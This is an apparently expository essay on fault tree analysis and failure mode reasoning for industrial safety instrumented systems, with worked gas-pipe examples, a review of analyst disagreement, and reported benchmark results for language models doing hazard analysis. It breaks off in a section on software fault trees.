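# Fault trees and failure-mode analysis of controller software, and whether they carry over to learned controllers

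## Safety instrumented systems and learned controllers

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, a programmed controller and shut-off equipment that brings an industrial process to a safe state when a hazard appears. Refineries, chemical works and power stations rely on them to prevent explosions and other major accidents. An SIS may stand idle for years, and a fault can stay hidden for just as long, so engineers try to work out by analysis how it could fail. Their standard tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. A much newer method, failure mode reasoning, derives part of the same analysis directly from the controller's software. Both methods developed around programs that people write and can read. Some plants have begun to use controllers whose behaviour comes from training, and it is unclear how much of this analysis applies to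 them.

*Reasoning with failures* (Jahanian and McIver, 2020) uses a gas pipe to explain safety instrumented systems (SIS). The pipe feeds a process that high pressure would endanger. Two sensors measure the pressure, and a logic solver, in practice an industrial computer, compares both readings with a limit. If the pressure is over the limit, the logic solver commands a valve to close. The valve is the final element, the part that physically acts on the plant. Closing the gas supply at high pressure is one safety function, and a large SIS performs dozens of them with shared hardware.

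Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014) counts electrical power and compressed air as parts of a safety instrumented system wherever the safety function depends on them. Designers also try to make the most likely failures move the plant towards a safe state. For example, if air pressure holds a gas valve open against a spring, a burst air line lets the spring close the valve and shut off the gas. This does not help if the valve has rusted open.

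### Protection and control

The plant's ordinary control system is separate from the protective system. It continuously adjusts flows, temperatures and levels to keep production within its normal range, and HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, observes that companies install it mainly for economic reasons. The protective system acts only on a demand, meaning an occasion when the process has strayed past its safe limits. If demands come no more than about once a year, engineers say the system works in low-demand mode. Its task is also simpler than the control system's. The gas pipe has one safe state, with the valve shut, and the program only has to determine when to shut it. A control system has no such state and must keep producing new settings for as long as the plant runs.

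This distinction is less clear for some processes. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems, defined the safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved, with a note that in some situations this state lasts only while something keeps controlling the process (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003). For example, a runaway chemical reaction may need emergency cooling or an injection of inhibitor, and closing a valve does not provide either.

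A control system that fails dangerously places a demand on the SIS, so the risk of an accident depends on how often both systems fail. For a control system built outside the standard's rules, IEC does not let designers assume a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. At that rate, if the SIS fails to respond to one demand in a hundred, an accident happens on average about once in 1,100 years. This calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently, which they may not do if they share a pressure sensor. When the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller lets the pressure rise and the SIS's logic solver receives the same false reading. IEC therefore requires a special analysis before designers share a device in this way.

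### Measuring and classifying failure

The one-in-a-hundred figure is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function does not act when the plant needs it. Sensors, logic solver and valve form a chain that fails if any link fails, so for small values their PFDs simply add:

PFD of the function = PFD of sensors + PFD of logic solver + PFD of final elements

In LANL's example, a function's PFD must stay below 0.01. One design team gets an allowance of 0.002 for the sensors and logic solver, and another gets 0.005 for the valve, so the total of 0.007 meets the target. The larger allowance for the valve is realistic, since HSE says actuators are often the least reliable part of the chain.

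IEC sorts the required reliability of safety functions into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL). For low-demand mode they are as follows.

| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

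The standard's second edition, IEC (2016), has replaced the first, and the bands remain in use. Single functions at SIL 4 are rare in process plants, and IEC tells designers to avoid them where they reasonably can, such as by changing the process or adding another layer of protection.

Failures that nobody notices contribute most to the PFD. Jahanian, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, call a failure dangerous if it prevents the function from responding to a real hazard. It is a dangerous undetected failure if the system's own diagnostics also miss it, as they might miss a pressure sensor stuck at a plausible value. Suppose that such failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and that technicians test the sensor every τ hours. Just after a test, the chance that the sensor has failed is close to zero. Just before the next one it has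 climbed to about λτ. The average over the interval is

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

In a case study of a boiler, Jahanian and colleagues assume that each sensor has 50 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours and is tested every two years (17,520 hours). The probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one sensor is then about 0.00044, and testing every year would halve it. These figures hold only if the test finds every hidden fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why real tests miss some. For example, a full test would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder.

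The opposite error is a spurious trip, a shutdown when there is no hazard. Spurious trips interrupt production, and the specification of an SIS limits how often they may happen. The effect of a sensor fault depends on the hazard. On the gas pipe, a reading that is too low hides the danger, and one that is too high can close the valve unnecessarily. On the boiler, where the danger is too little water in the drum, a reading that is too high hides the danger, and one that is too low can cause a spurious trip.

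Engineers also classify failures by origin, which matters more for learned controllers than any of the numbers so far. Wear and corrosion cause random failures. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail, but a large population of sensors fails at a predictable rate, so λ can be measured. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation, and recur whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer enters the pressure limit as 980 bar where the specification has 98, the valve will stay open at every dangerous pressure below 980 bar until someone corrects the program. Replacing the computer will not help if the new one runs the same program. IEC holds that systematic failures have no statistical rate, because engineers cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, including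 those that training leaves in a neural network.

The second sensor on the gas pipe protects against random failure, but much less against common cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several redundant components together. If two sensors with a PFD of 0.00044 each fail independently, the probability that both are out of action is about 0.0000002, the figure Jahanian and colleagues obtain for pairs of level sensors on the boiler. If one failure in a hundred affects both sensors, because the same technician miscalibrated them or the same sludge blocked both connections, that probability is more than twenty times higher. The usual remedy is diversity, meaning sensors that work on different principles or software from different suppliers. Two computers running the same faulty program offer no redundancy against that fault, and the same is true of two copies of one network.

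### A program made of function blocks

The program in the logic solver is usually a diagram. An engineer draws it by connecting function blocks, which are small standard operations such as an average, a comparison with a threshold or a logical OR. A supplier's library may hold about a hundred types. The behaviour of each block is fixed and known, and only the selection and the connections are peculiar to the plant. Jahanian and McIver give two possible programs for the gas pipe, in which i1 and i2 are the sensor readings, K is the pressure limit and o is the command to close the valve:

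```
Averaging program:   w = (i1 + i2) / 2
                     o = (w > K)

Comparing program:   v = (i1 > K)
                     z = (i2 > K)
                     o = v OR z
```

While both sensors are healthy, the two programs do the same thing. Suppose K is 98 bar and the true pressure reaches 104 bar while the first sensor is stuck at 60. The average is 82, so the averaging program leaves the valve open, while the comparing program closes it because the second sensor reads 104. The comparing program is also more prone to spurious trips. At a true pressure of 90 bar, it closes the valve if one sensor reads 100, whereas the averaging program leaves it open because the average is 95.

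Anyone who can read the diagrams can find this difference, but on a real plant it takes a long time. The program in the boiler study had over 2,170 blocks and performed 34 safety functions. Reviewers at least have a written specification to check the program against. *What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025) gives a typical requirement, that a valve must receive a close command if the tank pressure exceeds 98 bar. Jahanian also criticizes these specifications because they state what the system must do but seldom what it must never do, so a fault that violates no written requirement can pass every check until the plant is running. He recommends inspecting the program itself as well.

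### What a learned controller is

A neural network is also a program built from small standard operations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the one before, and the last layer gives the control action, such as a valve position. ReLU or a similar function lets a large enough network approximate almost any continuous relation between readings and actions, whereas without one, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

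Three neurons are enough for the gas pipe, the last of them without a ReLU:

```
h1 = max(0, i1 - i2)
h2 = max(0, i2)
y  = h1 + h2 - 98        (close the valve if y > 0)
```

Pressure readings are never negative here, so h1 + h2 equals the larger of the two readings, and the network behaves exactly like the comparing program. With different weights, the same three neurons behave like the averaging program: h1 = max(0, i1), h2 = max(0, i2) and y = h1/2 + h2/2 − 98.

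In practice, engineers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. When they train it on examples with correct answers, a computer starts from random weights. It then compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, doesn't require correct answers. The controller acts in a plant or a simulator, a formula scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more frequent.

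Suppose an engineer trains the three neurons on records from the gas pipe in which both sensors were always working and agreed. The larger of two equal readings is also their average, so weights that compute the larger reading, weights that compute the average, and any number of mixtures of the two all fit the records perfectly. But if a sensor sticks at a low reading, taking the larger reading preserves the protection, while averaging loses it. The engineer who chose between averaging and comparing in a function block program could at least have known that there was a choice. In the trained network, nobody wrote a requirement for h1. An engineer can print every weight, but there is no specification of what each neuron should do to check it against.

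Learned controllers already run industrial equipment. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of plant automation, reported that several of its reinforcement learning agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In the initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less power, and operators had to intervene much less often. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to its existing production control system to keep the plant's safety functions. The algorithm's name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, suggests a kernel method rather than a neural network, but for safety analysis this difference matters less than the fact that training produces the mapping from readings to actions in both. In guidance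 that predates such installations, HSE told inspectors to treat any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and to expect an adequate assessment of its risks.

### Three things to borrow

Such an assessment could borrow three things from the practice of safety instrumented systems, and they ask for very different knowledge of the controller.

A fault tree can include a neural network as easily as a valve, because the tree does not depend on how its components work internally. The analyst must still know which failures to include, and needs a probability for each one to calculate a numerical result. According to the IEC, systematic failures have no such probability.

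Failure mode reasoning, the formal analysis of the program, works backwards through blocks whose individual behaviour is known. A ReLU network meets this condition because its operations are as simple as any in a function block library. It is more doubtful that the analysis would give useful answers when each neuron combines hundreds of inputs with both positive and negative weights.

Separating protection from control requires no knowledge of how the network works internally, but independent sensors must be able to detect the hazard in time, and the protective system must be able to reach a safe state without the controller's help. A gas plant can usually be made safe by closing valves, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent shutdown.

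## How a fault tree is built, and how much depends on the analyst

Engineers at Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of intercontinental ballistic missiles. The method later spread to aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power, and in 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Fault Tree Handbook*. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) surveys more than 150 papers and still refers readers to the handbook for a comprehensive introduction. A fault tree is a diagram of events, usually failures of some part of the system, connected by gates that show how failures combine. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

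### One tree, step by step

Suppose the gas pipe has two block valves in series, so that closing either one stops the gas. The analyst first chooses the top event, here "gas keeps flowing although the pressure is over the limit". The wording has to be narrow because "the SIS fails" would cover both a failure to act and a spurious trip, which have different causes and need separate trees. Gas keeps flowing only if both valves stay open, but one valve closing by mistake interrupts production. An AND gate in the tree for dangerous failures therefore becomes an OR gate in the tree for spurious trips. Belland, in *Using Fault Trees to Analyze Safety-Instrumented Systems*, gives this swap as a general rule for the gates below the top one.

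The analyst then identifies the immediate causes of that event. Going straight to a distant cause, such as sludge in the sensor line, would skip everything between the sensor and the valve, where other causes may enter. Gas keeps flowing only if valve 1 and valve 2 are both open, so an AND gate joins these two conditions. Each valve stays open if it sticks or if it receives no close command, so an OR gate joins these causes for each valve. The command fails to arrive if the logic solver fails or if neither sensor signals the high pressure. The analyst stops at failures that need no further breakdown, called basic events.

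```
Gas keeps flowing at high pressure
  AND
    Valve 1 stays open
      OR
        V1  valve 1 sticks open
        N   no close command
    Valve 2 stays open
      OR
        V2  valve 2 sticks open
        N   no close command

N: no close command
  OR
    L   logic solver fails
    Neither sensor reports the high pressure
      AND
        S1  sensor 1 reads too low
        S2  sensor 2 reads too low
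```

Voting arrangements need more care, because designers specify how many sensors must work and the analyst has to convert that into how many must fail. If a program closes the valves when two of four sensors read high, three sensors must fail before protection is lost. An analyst who copied "two of four" from the design into the tree would show too few failures. In general, a program that needs m of n sensors fails when n − m + 1 of them fail.

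The event N appears twice in the tree, so the analyst cannot simply work upwards and multiply at the AND gate. The tree has to be reduced to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Written as logic, the reduction is short:

```
Top = (V1 OR N) AND (V2 OR N)
    = (V1 AND V2) OR (V1 AND N) OR (N AND V2) OR N
    = (V1 AND V2) OR N
    = (V1 AND V2) OR L OR (S1 AND S2)
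```

The combinations "V1 and N" and "N and V2" drop out in the third line because N alone is enough. Three minimal cut sets remain: the logic solver, the pair of sensors and the pair of valves. Engineers often use this list before they calculate anything, because a cut set with a single member, such as the logic solver here, is a component with no backup.

The probabilities come from the boiler study by Jahanian and colleagues, in which sensors and valves are tested every two years. A sensor has a PFD of 0.000438. The logic solver has a PFD of 0.0002, the sum of 0.00019 for the processor and 0.00001 for its communication link. Each valve has a much higher PFD of 0.0130.

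| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Both sensors | 0.000438 × 0.000438 | 0.0000002 |
| Both valves | 0.0130 × 0.0130 | 0.00017 |
| Sum | | 0.00037 |

The sum lies in the SIL 3 band. Without the reduction, the analyst would have multiplied 0.0132 by 0.0132 at the top gate and obtained 0.00017, less than half the right answer. The analyst would have counted the failure of the single logic solver as two independent failures.

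### How firm the number is

The product for the valves is slightly too low. Each valve is least reliable just before a test, and if technicians test both on the same day, their worst periods coincide. At time t after the test, the chance that both have failed is about (λt)². Averaged over the interval τ, this is (λτ)²/3, whereas multiplying the two average PFDs gives (λτ/2)², or (λτ)²/4. Correcting for this raises the figure for the valves to about 0.00023 and the total to 0.00043. In Belland's example, which also allows for common causes, ordinary fault tree arithmetic gave 84% of the value from the standard's formula for a pair of valves. Some software corrects for this.

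Adding up cut sets can also err in the other direction. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the American electricity industry's research institute, warns that the usual approximation counts some failures twice. The error is very small when all the probabilities are small, but it can be significant when events more likely than 0.1 appear in many cut sets. This happened in the boiler study, where three cut sets contained the same pressure sensor failure, each time together with two level sensors being healthy, an event with a probability of 0.999. Adding the three nearly triples the pressure sensor's contribution. Using the same tree and failure data, Jahanian and colleagues obtained 0.00188 with this kind of approximation and 0.00100 with another setting of the same software. The higher value is in the SIL 2 band and the lower one is at the boundary of SIL 3.

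The tree leaves out common cause failures, which matter more for the gas pipe than either of these corrections. Analysts usually add a basic event for the joint failure and set its probability with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its partner. Belland uses 5%. For the valves, this gives a joint failure probability of 0.05 × 0.0130 = 0.00065, almost four times the original figure for the pair. With the same factor for the sensors, the total comes to about 0.00102, and the function falls from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The analyst has to choose the beta factor, often with little evidence from the plant itself.

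A sound PFD is not enough to claim a SIL. Belland's example system, with three sensors and two valves, has a PFD of 0.0047, but he calls it SIL 2 only "pending review of the architectural constraints", which are the standard's rules on minimum redundancy. The designers must also show that they have controlled systematic failures, which the PFD calculation omits.

A fault tree can still be useful when the failure probability it gives is doubtful. In Belland's example, the valves contribute to 89% of the failures on demand, so a better logic solver would hardly help. Testing the valves every four months instead of every two years would reduce the PFD from 0.0047 to about 0.0010. An engineer can compare such options even if all the failure rates are somewhat wrong, as long as the tree includes the causes that matter.

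### Who decides what can fail

Reducing a fault tree to cut sets is mechanical, but the analyst must choose which events to include. Jahanian and colleagues write that fault tree analysts "know" how the system fails and build a tree to summarize that knowledge. Suppose maintenance staff sometimes leave open a bypass line around the two valves, for a total of nine hours a year. The gas then flows past both valves whatever the sensors report. This event has a probability of about 0.001, needs no second failure, and would nearly quadruple the PFD of the tree above. If the analyst omits it because they have never seen a bypass left open, the calculation will not reveal the omission.

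The gates depend on the analyst's knowledge too. In the tree above, the sensors are under an AND gate because the analyst assumes that one good reading is enough to close the valves. That assumption is false if the program averages the readings. Jahanian and McIver note that manual analysis depends critically on knowing such details of the program, and a typical program has hundreds of inputs.

The analyst also has to judge where to stop. "Valve 1 sticks open" is a convenient basic event because manufacturers publish failure rates for valves. An analyst who went further would find causes such as rust, a broken spring or dirt in the air supply. Dirt in the air supply may affect both valves, so stopping at the valve can hide a common cause. But failure data for such detailed causes are scarce, so an analyst who goes further has to guess more of the probabilities.

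Engineers can search for causes systematically before they draw a tree. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each component could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines guide words such as "no" or "insufficient" with process quantities such as coolant flow, and discusses whether each combination could happen. These methods make it harder to forget a component or a quantity, but people still have to recognize the danger. In their survey of automatic construction methods, Lima and Gascard still call building the tree a significant bottleneck, and they warn that modelling large systems by hand increases the risk of an incomplete analysis.

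### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The ASSURANCE project, funded by the European Union from 1998 to 2001, measured how much results depend on the analyst. Seven experienced organizations, among them Det Norske Veritas, the Dutch institute TNO and HSE's major hazards unit, analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the plant once and shared the answers to their questions. They first identified hazards by their own methods and then estimated how often the accidents would happen. The organizers also set a list of common scenarios so that the estimates could be compared. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues reported the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

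The teams' hazard lists differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important events. The teams also gave different meanings to words such as "likely" and "catastrophic".

The frequency estimates varied much more. Six teams calculated them, some using fault trees or event trees (which trace an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes) and two using only general industry data. After seeing the results, the organizers fixed several assumptions and had the teams recalculate. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the scenarios.

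| Scenario | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Major leak from the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a pressurized tank | 26 | about 30 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement over the 10-inch pipe came from assumptions about its length and hours of use, not about how pipes break. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and another assumed 900 metres in constant use. These assumptions alone make the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 4,000. Once every team considered 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, the estimates nearly agreed. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of the original spread to the exercise itself, because the scenarios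 were ambiguously worded and the teams had little contact with plant staff, who in an ordinary analysis could have told them the pipe's length.

The truck unloading arm is a more troubling case. After the recalculation, five teams' estimates were within a factor of 40 of each other, but the sixth was 350 times higher than the next highest. That team had divided the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves during unloading, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges wrongly. General failure data existed only for the breaking arm, so the team had to guess the other three, and its guesses dominated the result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic and treat it as an outlier. It may well be too high, but a truck can drive off while connected, and the exercise had no accident record to check any of the six estimates against.

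Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm. But their figures give a factor of about 600 for the ship unloading arm and more than 3,000 for the truck's tank. They also cite an earlier European exercise in which individual teams gave error ranges much narrower than the differences between the teams. An analyst's error range is therefore a poor guide to what another analyst would find.

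Lauridsen and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that the teams using probabilities largely agreed on how to rank the scenarios. Four of the six considered failure of the ship unloading arm the most probable, and all six put rupture of a truck's tank among the least probable. Such agreement is useful to a plant manager deciding where to spend money first. But the teams agreed less on the scenarios in between. One team ranked the 10-inch pipe scenario as the most probable, while another ranked it among the least probable.

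The seventh team counted how many independent failures an accident would require instead of calculating frequencies. Its ranking was almost the reverse, with rupture of a truck's tank among the most probable scenarios and failure of the ship unloading arm among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues object that a count of barriers means little without judging how good each barrier is. For example, the gas pipe's pair of sensors and pair of valves each require two failures, but the valves are almost 900 times more likely to fail together than the sensors are.

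A ranking is also not enough to assign a SIL, because each band is only a factor of ten wide. The ASSURANCE teams were estimating leaks from an entire site, which is a broader task than finding the PFD of one safety function with known components, so the spread in their results cannot be applied directly to an SIS. It does show that experts working from the same documents can differ by more than one band.

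*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how ten teams identified, modelled and quantified dependent failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany. The Centre ran such exercises hoping to reach agreed procedures.

### Estimating the hazards nobody listed

Comparing two analysts' hazard lists can show what one of them missed. To account for hazards that both missed, *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, applies a method that biologists use to count animals. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and both had to identify its hazards under the same safety standard. Independent auditors compared the contractors' lists halfway through the assessment phase, and different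 independent auditors compared them again at the end.

At the halfway point, the contractors had 45 and 33 hazards, of which only 22 matched. At the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. If the second contractor's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the share of it that the first contractor also found, 35 out of 41, estimates the share of all hazards that the first contractor found. The estimated total is then

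N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂ = 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47

where N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the lists and N₁₂ is the number of hazards on both. The contractors had found 46 different hazards between them, so the formula suggests that about one was missing from both lists. Each contractor alone had found 85 to 87.5% of the estimated total. The omissions were not always exotic: one team had overlooked excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

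The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the result is biased if some hazards are easier to find than others. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so both would tend to miss hazards that such experience does not cover. The formula would then give too low a total. This is a particular concern for new technology, where engineers have few past failures to draw on.

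The contractors also disagreed about how severe the consequences would be, though they gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity. For two hazards the ratings were three grades apart, with one contractor choosing negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation in the designs, such as one using more toxic materials.

### Language models as assistants

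Large language models can list many possible failures in minutes, so several groups have tested whether they can take over some of this work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) had GPT-4o look for hazards in a simple application that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards for under two dollars, then merged them into 50 with human supervision. This was an illustration, not a measured test, but it suggests that finding enough candidate hazards is no longer the difficulty.

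Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a process plant and compared the resulting HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity of wording, but only 19 to 37% of the accident scenarios were valid, and the proposed safeguards were mostly procedures for staff. A reviewer skimming such a worksheet could easily mistake it for competent work. The models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind current ones.

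*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models, found a similar gap between description and judgement. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial projects and involve a car producing unintended drive force. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe the hazard and then rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how well the driver could control it. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a risk class. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but they often left out details such as a downhill road. The best score for the risk class was 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. A few simple rules, with no language model, scored 0.171.

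Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them miss more dangerous cases. The share of cases they rated as needing no safety class when one was needed rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

Such scores measure agreement with one expert answer, but experts also disagree with each other. Two engineers who independently reviewed each SAFARI case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, far better than the models did, but they were checking analyses that workshops had already produced. The two defence contractors, who did their analyses from scratch, agreed on the severity of only 66% of their shared hazards. Ordinary disagreement between analysts may therefore explain part of the models' shortfall, though hardly most of it.

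Results are better where people remain in charge. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, report 70 to 90% accuracy for FMEA done with a language model and validated by people, although badly drawn diagrams markedly reduced it. In a manufacturing example, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured procedure improved a model's hazard list and saved experts time compared with a traditional workshop. The list was still less complete than one made by experts alone. Shentu and Trapp (2025) limit the model's role further by having the analyst build the fault tree and the model only suggest causes that may be missing from it. A bad suggestion therefore takes only a moment of the analyst's attention.

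Fewer results exist for complete fault trees. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests a related skill, finding a fault using an existing tree, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded in 41.4% of cases. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the minimal cut sets of a tree drafted by a model with those of an expert's tree, because two trees can look different and have the same logic. The measures are precision, the share of the draft's cut sets that are also in the expert's tree, and recall, the share of the expert's cut sets that the draft reproduces.

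The gas pipe example shows why this is a better test than similar wording. If a model names every event correctly but puts an OR gate where the two valves need an AND gate, its draft tree has four cut sets. Two are correct, and one of the expert's three is missing, so precision is 50% and recall is 67%. The calculated PFD rises from 0.00037 to about 0.026, which changes the rating from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Kim and colleagues plan to apply their measures to nuclear case studies with trees built by experts. The ammonia store example suggests that a draft's score will depend partly on which expert built the reference tree.

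## Fault trees for software: working backwards through code

In the gas pipe's fault tree, one basic event, "logic solver fails", stands for the whole computer, but its probability of 0.0002 doesn't account for faults in the program. This is common practice; Zeller, Höfig and Schwinn (2021) write in *ArChes*, a proposal from Siemens, that industrial safety analyses mostly treat control software as a black box.

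Analysts use a software fault tree to find out whether code can produce a hazardous output, and under what conditions. They do not calculate how often, because software does not wear out and its faults have no failure rate. An extra basic event called "program is wrong" would therefore be of little use. In *Fault Trees and Software PRA*, a lecture at the University of Glasgow, Johnson advises leaving out probabilities and removing any path to the hazard that the tree reveals. Correcting a faulty line of code removes that cause permanently, whereas a replacement valve can rust like the old one.

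Software can also run reliably for a long time and still contain a fault. NASA's *Software Fault Tree Analysis*, a handbook chapter for engineers, describes air traffic control software that had been very reliable in the United States. When American controllers tried to move it to Britain, the map folded in half at the Greenwich meridian because the program could not handle both east and west longitudes. American traffic had never triggered the fault.

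### From the output back to the input

*Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986) describes a method that starts where an ordinary fault tree reaches the computer, for example at "no close command". The analyst assumes that the program has just produced the hazardous output and works backwards one statement at a time to find what must have been true before each. Leveson provides a template, a small piece of fault tree, for every common kind of statement. For an if statement, an OR gate joins two possibilities: the condition was true and the "then" part caused the event, or the condition was false and the "else" part caused it. For a loop, either the event was already present and the loop never ran, or the loop ran and its last iteration caused the event.

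If the conditions along a path contradict each other, the program cannot produce the hazard by that path, and the analyst can stop tracing it. If the path reaches an input without a contradiction, some plant state or faulty sensor can produce the hazard.

Take a version of the gas pipe program in which the programmer has tried to allow for a dead sensor, which reads close to zero:

```
1   if i1 < 5 then p := i2
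2             else p := (i1 + i2) / 2
3   close := (p > 98)
```

The hazard is that `close` is false while the true pressure is over 98 bar. Going backwards from the last line gives:

```
After line 3:    close is false
Before line 3:   p <= 98
Before line 1:   (i1 < 5   AND  i2 <= 98)
                 OR
                 (i1 >= 5  AND  i1 + i2 <= 196)
```

The analyst now compares the last condition with what can happen in the plant. When both sensors are accurate and the pressure is over 98 bar, i2 is over 98 and the sum is over 196, so neither alternative can hold and the valve closes. It also closes if sensor 1 is dead and sensor 2 is accurate. But the programmer, who checked sensor 1 for this failure, forgot to check sensor 2. If sensor 2 is dead and sensor 1 is accurate, i2 is 0 and the second alternative holds for every pressure up to 196 bar, twice the limit.

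A matching check on sensor 2 would not be enough, because a sensor stuck at 60 bar does not look dead. If the other sensor is accurate, the valve then stays open up to 136 bar. Leveson suggests using the tree to decide where a program needs checks while it runs. Here the program could close the valve whenever the two readings differ by more than 10 bar. When the readings are closer than that and one sensor is accurate, the average is at most 5 bar too low, so the valve closes at any pressure over 103 bar. This check causes more spurious trips, since a dead sensor now shuts off the gas even at normal pressure.

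### The weakest precondition

Computer scientists call the condition before line 1 a weakest precondition. According to Yoon, Cha and colleagues, in *Detecting Common Mode Failures in N-Version Software Using Weakest Precondition Analysis*, the weakest precondition of a program S for an outcome Q describes the starting states from which S is certain to finish and leave Q true. "Weakest" means that the condition covers all such states. "Both readings are zero" also guarantees that the valve stays open, but it covers only one case of many. Three rules are enough for the example:

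```
wp(x := e, Q)                =  Q with e written in place of x
wp(S; T, Q)                  =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
wp(if c then S else T, Q)    =  (c AND wp(S, Q))
                                OR (NOT c AND wp(T, Q))
```

Programmers normally use these rules to prove a program correct, with Q as the desired result, but in a software fault tree Q is the hazard. If the weakest precondition reduces to a contradiction, no input can produce the hazard, and if it reduces to something that is always true, every input produces it. NASA mentions only these two extremes. Most programs, like the one above, fall in between, and the analyst has to judge whether the dangerous inputs can occur.

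The AND and OR in the third rule are the gates of Leveson's template for an if statement. In *Software fault trees and weakest preconditions*, Clarke and McDermid (1993) use this correspondence to give software fault trees an exact meaning. They also criticize the templates that Leveson and colleagues later produced for the programming language Ada. They argue that these templates start from the ways a statement can fail instead of working back from a system hazard, which makes them closer to FMEA and confusing for engineers used to ordinary fault trees. The templates also cover only errors of logic, so they miss a compiler that mistranslates a correct program or a memory cell that changes its value. Analysts can partly make up for this by examining the machine-level code. Leveson reports a study of a weapon's fuze which found that single-bit hardware errors could arm it too early. The software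 was then redesigned to detect these errors and leave the weapon a dud.

Loops are harder because the analyst has to describe the effect of any number of iterations in one formula. A program that never terminates also has no final state for a weakest precondition to apply to, yet the missing answer may itself be the hazard. In Leveson's example, a program refines the solution of an equation until two successive answers differ by less than a set tolerance, and the hazard is that it needs more iterations than the available time allows. One path requires the iteration counter to have reached its maximum before the loop began, which is a contradiction because the counter starts at zero. The other path leads back to the input, because the answers converge too slowly for some starting values. The program can reject such values, or the designers can add sensors to make false input less likely.

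### What analysts have found with it

About 1,200 lines of assembly language controlled the FIREWHEEL spacecraft's flight and telemetry. According to NASA, engineers had already tested the code extensively when a fault tree analysis revealed an unforeseen environmental condition that could have led to the loss of the craft.

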